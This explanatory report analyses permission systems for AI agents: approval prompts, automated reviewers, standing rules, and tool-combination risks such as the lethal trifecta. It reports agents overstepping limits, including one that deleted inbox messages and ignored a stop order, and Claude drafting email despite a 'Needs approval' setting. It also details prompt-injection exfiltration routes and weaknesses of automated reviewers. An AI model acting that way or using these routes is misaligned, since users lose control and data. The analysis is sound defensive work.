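The testers also had little to lose by approving a command that deletes everything, because they were working in someone else's test environment. Developers might read more carefully when their own work is at risk. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, and dangerous commands in real use are probably much rarer than one per session, which would make them harder to watch for.

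Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results don't show whether a few people catch nearly everything or everyone catches a little, or whether one scare makes people more careful afterwards. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers blocked harmless commands, so a tester who refused everything would count as a success.

These weaknesses make 13.6% a poor estimate of how real developers perform, but they probably don't reverse the result of the comparison. Even at four times the testers' rate, developers would block only 54%.

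Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and used a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. But users had chosen their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The figures also don't show how often each kind of session was flagged.

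Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the experiment. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes the closest equivalent, a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over about 40,000 plays, the average player caught two thirds of the threats, far more than Anthropic's testers. But the players knew to expect threats, and about a third of the commands were threats.

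The two results are consistent if most of the testers' failures came from not looking. The game's players, who expected danger, caught much more of it than the testers did, though they saw different commands and had chosen to take part. They still missed a third of the threats, so inattention is not the whole problem. The threat they missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% of players approved. This command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server, and its text was visible just above the prompt.

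About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked `rm -rf dist/`, a routine command for deleting old build files, 45% of the time. Wauters expects this kind of noise to eventually make users less vigilant.

### Why people reject plans

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before starting work, compared with 3% of permission prompts, so they evidently read some of the program's questions.

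Several differences could explain this. Plans come up less often than commands. They are written in ordinary language and describe the work as a whole, which the user cares about and knows best. Rejecting a plan can also lead Claude to produce a better one, whereas rejecting a command mostly causes delay.

But users may reject a harmless plan because it uses the wrong library or does more work than they wanted. Plans are probably wrong more often than single commands are dangerous, so some of the gap would exist even if people read both equally carefully. Anthropic hasn't reported a test with a dangerous step hidden in a plan, and users might miss such a step too.

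The figure is still a reason to ask users to approve a plan instead of each command. The assistant could ask once whether it should find Dana's contract, save it to the shared folder and post a message to the team. The user could easily notice an unwanted step, such as deleting the old draft. However, approving a plan limits the agent only if something checks its later actions against the plan. A plan made before the agent has read any email also can't anticipate what the email will lead it to do.

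### How the automated reviewer decides

Anthropic calls the arrangement auto mode, and since August 14, 2026 it has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It handled each action as follows:

1. Tools that only read or search, and actions covered by the user's own narrow rules, go ahead without review.
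2. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect them later through version control, which keeps a history of changes.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the quick decision is to block, the reviewer considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
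5. If it still blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block.

After three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there is no user to ask, it stops.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. The agent therefore can't talk the reviewer into approving a call, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the reviewer. A person answering a prompt has neither protection, since the agent may have just given them a plausible reason to click "yes". But the reviewer also misses useful information. If the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

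The reviewer's instructions list more than twenty types of action to block, such as destroying data, turning off logging or searching for passwords. The reviewer must also judge whether the user authorised the action itself, because an action can serve the user's goal and still go beyond what they asked for. In one case Anthropic recorded, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project, and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The reviewer is supposed to block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

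Anthropic tested this version on three sets of actions:

| Test | Quick decision only | Full process |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions by staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreach missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes nearly all false alarms, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic accepted this because frequent false alarms would bring back the interruptions that auto mode is meant to remove. The test included only 52 cases of overreach, so the true rate of missed overreach could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

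In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The hardest problem is judging whether a request suits its purpose, which phone users also struggled to do, and the reviewer has only partly solved it. Anthropic says auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

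The reviewer has improved since then. The AI safety company Apollo Research attacked it with artificial examples over two weeks, and Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen it. Across all of Apollo's attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw, the share the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. The reviewer also now checks whether the destination of a code upload is public before allowing the upload.

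Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from another company, Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models running in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the reviewer helps, because only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against the same models without it. The results for OpenAI's Codex, a rival coding agent, are more informative. Its automated reviewer cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, though OpenAI has since released a new version.

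### From code to email

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans the following week. An assistant connected to Gmail, Slack and Dropbox can now act without a prompt unless the reviewer objects. Anthropic had strengthened auto mode across its products, but all the figures it published are for Claude Code.

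Nobody can take back an email once a client has read it, whereas a programmer can usually reverse a bad code edit. Coding agents also work mostly inside one project, which gives the reviewer a boundary to enforce, but an email assistant often has to carry information from one service to another.

If the apps' reviewer works like the one in Claude Code, it should handle crude attacks well. Suppose an email tells the assistant to send Dana's contract to a stranger. The reviewer doesn't receive that email, but it does receive the outgoing message, and can block it because the user never mentioned the address. A subtler mistake would be harder to catch, such as when the user asks the assistant to "tell the team" and it picks a Slack channel that has a plausible name but includes people from outside the company. The reviewer can't read the member list because it is in a tool result, but a user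 who saw the channel's name in a prompt might recognise the mistake at once.

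## Standing rules: deciding in advance

A user who wants neither constant prompts nor a model deciding for them can set standing rules. A standing rule is a decision made in advance to allow a whole class of actions, ask each time, or never allow them. For example, the email assistant's user could let it search mail freely, require it to ask before sending anything, and forbid it from deleting mail. "Always Allow" and the allow-rules that programmers write for Claude Code are also standing rules.

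Standing rules are appealing because they replace many hurried decisions with one considered decision. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT user describes repeatedly approving the same kind of edit to a Notion database. The user asks for a revocable setting that would always allow such edits but still require confirmation for destructive actions.

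An "allow" or "never" rule settles every later action it covers, while an "ask" rule leaves each decision to the user, who will face the same dialog and be just as rushed. Someone who sets every rule to "ask" is back to approving actions one by one. Standing rules can therefore work as intended only if people are willing to choose "allow" or "never".

### A simulated day with seven extra actions

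Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of sorting email, getting to the airport and wrapping up travel plans. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were needed to do what the user had asked. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

Yan compared three arrangements:

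- 34 people approved or denied every action.
- 44 people had an automated reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5, which let some actions through and passed the rest to the user. It could not block anything itself.
- 35 people first wrote four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

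| | Approve everything | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjusting for differences between actions and for their order, Yan found that the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving everything did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the reviewer arrangement, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most requested actions went through in all three groups.

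The 35 people wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", and 16 people chose "ask" for all four categories. They faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their "never" rules stopped 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 run. The "ask" rules turned the remaining 199 into prompts, and people approved 133 of those. In total, 148 overreach actions ran, and people had personally approved 133 of them.

The "ask" rules alone don't explain the poor result. People who had to approve everything said yes to 40.3% of the overreach. If the rule-writers had done the same with their 199 prompts, about 61% of all their overreach would have been blocked, roughly the same as in the first group. Instead they approved 66.8%, and their approval rate was the highest of the three groups for every one of the seven actions:

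| Overreach action | Approve everything | Automated reviewer | Own rules, if "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
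| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column exaggerates the difference because it leaves out people whose rules had already allowed or blocked the request, including the strictest people. But a gap remains when they are counted. Of the 35 people who wrote rules, 10 forbade all access to private information, yet 17 (49%) let the assistant read their bank transactions, 15 by approving the prompt and two through an "allow" rule. In the group that had to approve every action, 12 of 34 (35%) let the assistant read them.

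Yan's experiment doesn't show why rule-writers approved more. Perhaps they relaxed because they took a prompt as a sign that their rules were working. They felt no less in control than the other groups.

They also did not seem to think especially hard about the rules. Yan's timings imply that they spent about 31 seconds writing all four, or about eight seconds per rule, which is roughly how long people in the first group spent on each prompt.

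### Why people chose "ask"

Before the simulated day, Yan asked everyone about two examples in each category, such as paying a small fee for something they had requested and buying an extra they had not. The rule-writers answered 140 of these pairs and wanted the two examples treated differently in 66. In 53 of those 66 cases they wrote an "ask" rule, which is sensible when a category contains both welcome and unwelcome actions.

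But people also avoided committing themselves when their views were clear. In 22 cases, someone answered "never" to both examples or "do it automatically" to both, but only 11 of these became the corresponding rule. Rule-writers also saw prompts for 56 overreach actions that they had previously said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

Users might find it easier to commit to more specific rules. Yan suggests that if a user keeps approving messages to one person, the assistant could propose a rule that allows messages to that person only. Before the user chooses an "ask" rule, the assistant could also show how often that rule would interrupt them. For actions that are easy to reverse, a short countdown with a cancel button could replace the prompt.

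### What the experiment leaves open

The automated reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to the user, so the ones that ran in that group ran because a person approved them. If the reviewer had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all seven, but also three actions the user had requested: binning a promotional email, booking the airport ride and deleting a duplicate itinerary. Claude Code's reviewer can block actions itself, which mattered in Anthropic's experiment because the 1,053 testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

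The overreach in Yan's experiment was much milder than those commands. Yan counts any action beyond the original request as overreach, whether or not it does harm. Someone who reads "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip" and presses "Allow" may want the insurance. The experiment therefore shows that people's rules did not keep the assistant to its task, but not that the users were worse off. Publicly announcing that the user is away from home is harder to defend, and rule-writers approved it in about half of cases.

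Yan worked alone. The participants spent about 11 minutes on a scripted day with no real money or email at stake, and a single day can't show whether people would tighten their rules after a bad experience. Another weakness is that 19 of the 35 rule-writers joined in a later round of recruitment that assigned everyone to that group. Without them, the rules did even worse, blocking 25.0 points less than approving everything, although that estimate rests on only 16 rule-writers.

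### From a rule to a check

A standing rule also has to reach the software that enforces it. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Nothing outside the model enforced her instruction.

The 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed differ in how much control they leave the user at each stage between stating a rule and enforcing it:

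| Stage | More user control | Less user control |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the rule | The user writes conditions, or even program code | The user has no way to state one |
| Turning it into policy | The system uses the rule exactly as written | A model predicts the policy from the user's request |
| Enforcing it | Ordinary code checks each action, or the user does | The system trusts the agent to comply |

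Twelve of the 21 require little effort from the user and eleven define their rules formally, but none fully combines both with deterministic enforcement, which always gives the same answer to the same request.

Low effort conflicts with the other two qualities. Someone can type "don't delete anything important" in a few seconds, but a model then has to decide what "important" means. Deterministic code will enforce the model's interpretation even if it is wrong. A formal rule avoids this ambiguity, but the user has to specify which files they mean.

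The two systems that Michael and Roesner thought came closest both fall short. PRUDENTIA relies on asking the user to override its default policies, which takes effort. *AC4A* (2026) lets the user write a request, such as permission to see their July calendar, which a model turns into a formal permission for the user to check. However, it does not define its rules in a full formal system, and it relies on toolmakers to supply the code that checks permissions, which may itself call a model.

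The gap may be smaller than Michael and Roesner's conclusion suggests. A third system, FORGE, appears in their own lists for all three qualities. It translates plain-language rules into a formal language and enforces them deterministically. They don't explain why it falls short.

Users also need to be able to change or revoke a rule after setting it. Only six of the 21 systems clearly allow this, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Even then, revoking a permission may not remove the access it gave. In *AC4A*, two calendar permissions can overlap, so an agent that loses one may keep the same access through the other.

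### Rules that users could not revoke

In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents. They connected each to a test Gmail account or a folder where possible, tried every setting, then revoked the permission and checked whether the agent had lost access.

| Product | What the user could do | What the user could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chat | Set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | Make "Needs approval" always ask |
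| Claude Cowork | Grant access to a folder | Revoke that access within the app |
| ChatGPT chat | Approve or deny each action | Approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT agent mode | Nothing | Set any permissions for its remote browser |
| Codex | Turn automated review on or off for a session | Turn it on for some tools only |

The Claude result is the most troubling for anyone who relies on standing rules. With email drafts set to "Needs approval", Claude created one without asking, and the browser's log showed it had marked the call as not needing approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. A draft is harmless enough, but the model made a decision that the user had reserved. The only way to prevent this was to block the tool.

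Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, started each new session without the old permissions. But if the user reopened an earlier session, Cowork still had access to the folder, including any permission to delete files. ChatGPT's agent mode could open Gmail in its remote browser without the approval that ChatGPT's chat mode required.

### What the products offer now

ChatGPT has since gained standing rules. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings that users may see: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions and allow everything. Some prompts also offer "Always allow", but not to members of organisation-managed workspaces. Users can set different rules for two accounts connected to the same app. Changing a rule does not end ChatGPT's access to an account. To do that, users must disconnect the account.

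The "Allow low-risk actions" setting solves part of Yan's problem because it lets users set a rule between "allow" and "ask". But users give up some of the control that a standing rule is supposed to provide, because OpenAI's system determines which actions count as low-risk.

Codex now distinguishes more clearly between what the agent can reach and who approves exceptions. Its current guide, OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), explains that in the standard mode the agent can edit files in its workspace and run routine commands, but must ask before using the internet or going beyond the workspace. Users can enable automated review, which sends those requests to a model instead. The workspace boundary is the same in both modes, so changing the reviewer does not change what the agent can do without review.

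Claude's connectors still have the same three settings. Administrators can also apply them to a whole organisation, for example to let Claude search email but not send it, and users cannot override these limits, according to Anthropic's help page. But "Needs approval" may now mean even less than it did in June. Hartherz notes in *Claude*, a short guide to setting up connectors, that auto mode treats it as permission to go ahead. Auto mode is now the default in most Claude apps, so a user may have to choose "Blocked" to be sure that a tool won't run without their approval.

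Anthropic also offers broader grants. When someone asks Claude to use their connectors in a shared channel, Anthropic's documentation says a single "Allow" starts the task in auto mode, and Claude checks with the user before posting anything that looks sensitive. The *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes a rule that allows all actions on a chosen website, but Claude must still ask about every action on certain other sites. Anthropic has in effect added its own "ask" rule for those sites, which the user's "allow" cannot override.

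Writing precise rules for a large connector is still tedious. Rentman, which makes business software, offers a Claude connector with 55 tools, each with its own three-way setting. Claude also lets users set a whole category, such as all the tools that write or delete, but then one rule again covers very different actions.

### Learning rules from earlier choices

An assistant could spare the user this work by inferring the rules from what they have already approved. Wu and colleagues built such a predictor from their online experiment, in which people decided which personal data an imaginary assistant could share. It combines two methods:

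1. A recommendation system, similar to those that suggest films, finds people who made similar choices and predicts what this user would do. The predictor keeps only the predictions the system is most confident about, which cover 35% of requests.
2. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives those predictions along with the user's own earlier choices, age group, education, gender and attitudes to privacy. It then predicts whether the user would share the data and how confident it is.

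The predictor matched the user's choice 85.1% of the time, but a program that always shared would have been right 69.3% of the time, because users had agreed to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions. Without any of the user's earlier choices, the predictor scored only 66.9%, though it did refuse some requests. With choices from one to four earlier tasks, it reached 77.7%.

It withheld 14.8% of the data that users wanted to share, and shared 15.2% of the data that they had said it should never share. Wu and colleagues could raise accuracy to 94.4% by accepting only the model's most confident predictions, but these covered just 25.9% of requests, and the user would still have to decide the rest.

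Wu and colleagues also trained and tested the predictor only on answers of "always share" and "never share". They excluded the hardest cases, answers that applied to a single occasion, which made up more than half of the answers when a task needed the data. So the 85.1% describes how well the predictor works when people have already made up their minds, and Yan's participants mostly had not.

Accuracy here means agreement with the user, even when the user is wrong, so a perfect predictor would automatically repeat the oversharing that was common in this experiment. Some everyday approvals may also reflect tiredness, which is a problem for an assistant that learns from them. Salerno and colleagues found that time and fatigue affect how closely programmers monitor their agents. Someone who approves twenty prompts in a row late in the day may only want to finish, but the approvals would look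 like a firm preference.

### Rules that fit one case and fail the next

The predictor worked best for people who made much the same choice everywhere. It was right every time for 12.7% of users, but its accuracy averaged only 69.7% for the fifth of users it predicted worst. One person readily shared data about travel, health and their smart home but refused to share data about finance, shopping and social life. The predictor was right about this person 49.0% of the time, which is about chance. Wu and colleagues think it applied what it had learned from the first group of topics to the second, and vice versa.

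Even a separate rule for each topic would be too broad. For travel tasks, people chose "always share" 43.9% of the time for their calendar, but only 17.8% of the time for their cloud drive, which held documents such as passport scans. An "always share" rule for travel, written with flight times in mind, would also cover those scans.

*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for comparing ways to involve users in such decisions. It tests six permission assistants in three scenarios, with programs simulating three kinds of user. One assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule. Yan notes that in these tests, a rule that suited one case could fail in a later one.

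Brigham and colleagues give the example of an email asking the assistant to forward the details of a family reunion. Only the user may know whether the sender is a relative or a stranger. If the user approves the request because it came from a cousin, the assistant could turn that approval into a rule about the cousin, about the reunion or about forwarding family emails in general. All three rules fit the user's decision, but the last two would also let the assistant send the details to a stranger.

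No single design did best in all three scenarios. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the effort, but the results also depended on whether the simulated users got tired of prompts. Because these users were programs, the tests can't measure how often real people would accept an overly broad rule that an assistant proposed, or later notice that it had gone wrong.

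## What changes when a catalogue reaches hundreds of tools

A good rule about forwarding a family email is hard to write even when the assistant has only one tool for sending mail. With hundreds of tools, four other problems appear or get worse: the user has more decisions to make, more combinations of tools can do harm, more tools change after the user has approved them, and the list is more likely to include a tool that can do almost anything. Each problem needs its own remedy. For example, grouping tools reduces the number of decisions but doesn't help if a server's author rewrites one of the tools after the user has approved it.

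### How many tools an agent has

Zhu and colleagues counted the operations that ten popular services offer to outside programs. The counts ranged from 32 for Notion to 247 for Slack. MCP servers tend to be smaller. Yan collected 538 tools from 36 servers, an average of about 15 per server, so Rentman's connector, with 55 tools, is unusually large.

An assistant can therefore reach several hundred tools through about thirty ordinary servers, or through three services that expose all their operations. Zhu and colleagues list 465 operations and 111 scopes for Slack, Gmail and Dropbox together, but their figures for the individual services add up to 446 and 107. The 19 missing operations probably belong to Slack, because Zhu and colleagues wrote 266 single-operation test requests for Slack, 19 more than the number of operations they list for it.

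Most of these operations would go unused. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write requests involving the three services, with the goal of covering as many operations as possible. The 93 distinct requests used only 15.1% of the operations (about 70) and a third of the scopes. A larger set of requests would have used more, but a real user, who asks for similar things every week, might well use fewer.

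Researchers have mostly tested agents on much smaller catalogues. According to Zhu and colleagues, simulated applications typically offer between a few and 20 tools, and each scenario in Yang and colleagues' benchmark had six. Results from these tests may not hold for an agent that must choose among hundreds.

### The number of decisions

Participants in Yan's study who approved every action took 142.1 seconds for 18 decisions, or about 7.9 seconds each. This table shows how long it would take at that rate to decide once about everything in the Slack, Gmail and Dropbox catalogue. The last column gives the number of pairs, which matters for combinations of tools.

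| What the user approves | Entries | Time to decide each once | Pairs of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 465 | 61 minutes | 107,880 |
| Scopes | 111 | 15 minutes | 6,105 |
| Yan's consequence categories | 4 | half a minute | 6 |

These times are only illustrative, because Yan's participants read plain descriptions of specific actions, including the recipient or the price, whereas someone approving a whole catalogue would have to imagine what each operation might do. That person might need longer, or might give up and click through the list. Even at 7.9 seconds per decision, Yan's participants approved 40% of the overreach.

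An hour is reasonable for an administrator setting up a connector for thousands of colleagues, but too long for someone who wants a contract filed. However, a host doesn't have to ask about everything in advance. Runtime prompts cover only the tools the agent is about to use, and MiniScope requests only the scopes a plan needs, so the number of decisions depends on the user's tasks rather than the size of the catalogue. If the assistant ends up using 70 operations, one prompt for each would take about nine minutes in total, spread over weeks or months.

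The number of decisions is therefore the easiest of the four problems to solve, although it is the most obvious objection to a long manifest.

### Harmless tools that do harm together

Searching private mail and posting to a public website are each fairly safe alone, but an agent that can do both can publish the user's mail. A user who approves each tool separately may make two sensible decisions and still create this risk, because the list never shows the tools as a pair.

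A catalogue of *n* tools contains *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so doubling its size roughly quadruples the number of pairs. A catalogue of 465 tools has 107,880 pairs, and reviewing them all at 7.9 seconds each would take about 237 hours, or six working weeks. Some attacks need three tools, and the same catalogue contains 16.6 million sets of three. Somebody has to identify the very few combinations that are dangerous.

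Soon after Android appeared, *On Lightweight Mobile Phone Application Certification* (Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel, 2009) proposed a solution called Kirin, an installer that checks an app's manifest against nine rules, most of them about combinations of permissions. One rule rejects any app that can detect phone calls, record audio and use the internet, because such an app could record calls and upload them. Another rejects apps that can read the phone's precise location, use the internet and start automatically when the phone does, because they could track the owner all day.

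Kirin's rules flagged only ten of 311 popular Android apps, and five of those alarms may have been unnecessary because the apps seemed to have a good reason for the permissions they requested. Enck and colleagues could write the rules by hand because all Android apps choose from the same list of permissions. MCP servers have no common list, so a similar rule for agents has to refer to what tools do instead of what they are called.

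### Borrowed permissions

Kirin examined one app at a time, but apps can use each other's permissions. *Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) describes how an app that lacks a permission can get another app, called the deputy, to act for it. Android allows the action because the deputy has the permission.

They surveyed 872 apps, including the 16 that came with Android 2.2. Of these, 320 (37%) had a sensitive permission and also accepted messages from other apps through a component that could run in the background. These apps were at risk, but many may have had no usable weakness. The researchers then checked the preinstalled apps and found 15 actual weaknesses in five of them. For example, the buttons in Android's Settings app worked by sending a message to another part of Settings, which would accept the same message from any app. An app with no permissions could therefore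 turn on Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or GPS tracking without the user noticing.

Malicious apps can also collude. *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* notes that they can communicate directly, or through files and network connections that Android's own permission checks don't cover. If one app has permission to read contacts and another has permission to use the internet, together they can upload the contacts, and neither app's manifest shows this.

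Anyone who can email an assistant's user may be able to act through the assistant. A stranger can't search the user's mail or post to their Slack, but the assistant can, and it may follow instructions in the stranger's email.

Felt, Wang and colleagues proposed that when an app receives a message from a less privileged one, the operating system should reduce its permissions. An action then goes ahead only if every app that influenced it has the necessary permission. This stopped all the attacks they had found, though some apps would have to request more permissions to keep working. Applied strictly to an assistant, the defence would remove nearly all its permissions as soon as it read a stranger's email. The assistant would be safe but unable to file a contract from a new client. The defence also covers only actions that one app gets another to perform, so it does not stop a deputy from passing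 on private data that it obtained properly.

### The lethal trifecta

The best-known rule about combinations for agents comes from the programmer Simon Willison, who also coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three things:

- access to private data,
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written,
- a way to send information out.

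An attacker can plant an instruction in content the agent reads, and the agent may then fetch private data and send it to the attacker. Willison thinks MCP makes this more likely by encouraging people to mix tools from different sources. A vendor can close a reported leak in its own product, but it can't control which other tools the user connects.

Even a small catalogue can have the combination. An assistant connected only to Gmail has all three, since it can read private mail, receive messages from anyone, and send replies. The GitHub attack that Parkinson and colleagues described also needed just one server. A larger catalogue makes it harder to remove any one of the three, because more tools can supply it.

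Ways to send information out are especially hard to spot in a list of tools. Willison's posts on the trifecta from 2026 include two cases in which the tool sounded harmless:

- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. Those messages could include images from outside websites, and the mail program requested each image when the user opened the message. An attacker's instruction could make the agent put a download link for a private file into an image's address, which then reached the attacker's server.
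- Claude's tool for reading web pages refused addresses that the model had made up, so that it could not put private data in them. But it did follow links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to find the user's profile by following them. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

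A manifest would have listed these as tools for emailing oneself and reading a web page. Even a careful administrator would probably not have counted either as a way to send data to strangers.

Willison advises removing one of the three, usually the ability to send data out, since an agent without private data or outside content is much less useful. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that does this by restricting outgoing network requests. An injected instruction may still distort an answer, but it is much less likely to send anything to the attacker. OpenAI's security chief said the mode isn't meant for everyone, because it makes ChatGPT less useful.

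### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta from leaks to other kinds of harm. It says that within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs,
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data,
- [C] it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should act only under the supervision of a person or some other reliable check. Meta's example is an email assistant, which could comply in any of three ways. It could read only messages from trusted senders, which removes [A]. It could work in a test environment without private data, which removes [B]. Or it could write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft, which removes [C]. An agent may also change which of the three it has during a session, for example by researching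 on the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

A rule like this scales much better than reviewing pairs. A host would need three labels for each tool, or 1,395 for the 465 operations, and could then work out which properties a session has. Each new tool needs only three more labels, however many tools there already are.

One objection is that a pair the rule permits can still be dangerous. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed [C] because the trifecta had covered only data theft, but later added that Meta was wrong to mark the combination of [A] and [C] as safe. An agent without private data could still do damage if it reads a malicious page and can change things. For instance, a research agent might submit hundreds of forms because it followed instructions on a web page. Willison noted that an exception for this pair would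 spoil the rule's simplicity.

Ordinary tasks also often need all three properties. To file Dana's contract, the assistant searches an inbox that anyone can write to, handles a private document, and posts to Slack. The rule therefore requires supervision, which usually means a prompt. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw in prompts. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly, and that human approval doesn't suit agents working in the background. Restricting the assistant to trusted recipients would work better, provided somebody has checked who is in the Slack channel.

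Every attack failed in Trajectory Labs' test of Claude, which suggests that the rule may also be stricter than necessary. An Anthropic engineer joked that the company should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta", but Willison would like independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package tells the agent to fetch some files with a second package before running the tests. The second package steals the user's data, but the command looks like ordinary preparation to a reviewer.

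Earlier defences against prompt injection also looked strong until attackers could adapt to them. Willison summarises an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. According to their original evaluations, most of these defences let almost no attacks succeed. Attackers who could try repeatedly and learn from failures got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Models have improved since, but Trajectory Labs used 72 fixed scenarios, so even with ten attempts at each, its result is weak evidence of how models would handle an attacker who keeps changing the attack.

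### Labelling errors and tracked data

Rules about combinations also depend on correct labels, and a larger catalogue has more labels that could be wrong. On 100 unseen tools, Yan's labelling model was right about the sensitivity of a tool's data in 77.8% of cases, and right about whether the tool affects anyone outside the user's own environment in 86.9%. Yan chose many difficult tools, so errors should be rarer in an ordinary catalogue.

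Even rare labelling errors become likely in a large catalogue, and an attacker needs only one missed tool to send data out. Suppose a labeller has a 1% chance of missing each tool that can send data, and its errors are independent. With 10 such tools, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With 100, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

A system can use information-flow control to track the data that moves between tools, instead of banning combinations of tools. It labels data as, for example, "private" or "untrusted" and checks the labels before each tool call. The assistant could then have access to both private mail and a public website, as long as nothing it posts comes from the mail.

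A language model mixes everything it has read, so if it has read one private email, the system may have to treat all its later output as private, and soon the agent can't send anything. Splitting the work among several agents helps, because each reads less. However, *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that the number of connections to monitor can then grow with the square of the number of agents, the same growth that makes pairs of tools unmanageable. The study preserved more of the system's usefulness by giving sensitive tools only to particular agents.

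### Tools that change after approval

A user approves a tool as it works that day, but its author may later change what it does. Browser extensions raise the same problem. If an update to a Chrome extension needs a permission that would trigger a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts. This works because Chrome's permissions come from a fixed list, so the browser can tell whether the new version requests more than the old one.

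Android once handled a similar situation badly. For *Sleeping Android* (2013), Sellwood and Crampton wrote an app that requested three permissions that their phone's version of Android didn't have yet. Two were for reading and changing the call log, and one was for reading external storage. Android ignored the unknown permissions and installed the app without asking the user to approve any.

They then installed the next version of Android, which did define the three permissions. Android granted them to the app without notifying the user. The next time the app ran, it read the phone numbers in the call log, added a false entry and listed files in the phone's storage, while the screen showed only "Hello World". Sellwood and Crampton called these dormant permissions. The app's settings page listed the new permissions, but to notice the change, the user would have had to check the page after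 the upgrade and remember that they had not been there before.

In this case, the list of possible permissions had changed but the app had not. The list changed with most versions of Android. Sellwood and Crampton counted 16 permissions added between Android 2.2 and 4.1, about 12% of the 130 that Google documented. In 4.1 alone, Google also changed the labels of 47 permissions, mostly to make them clearer.

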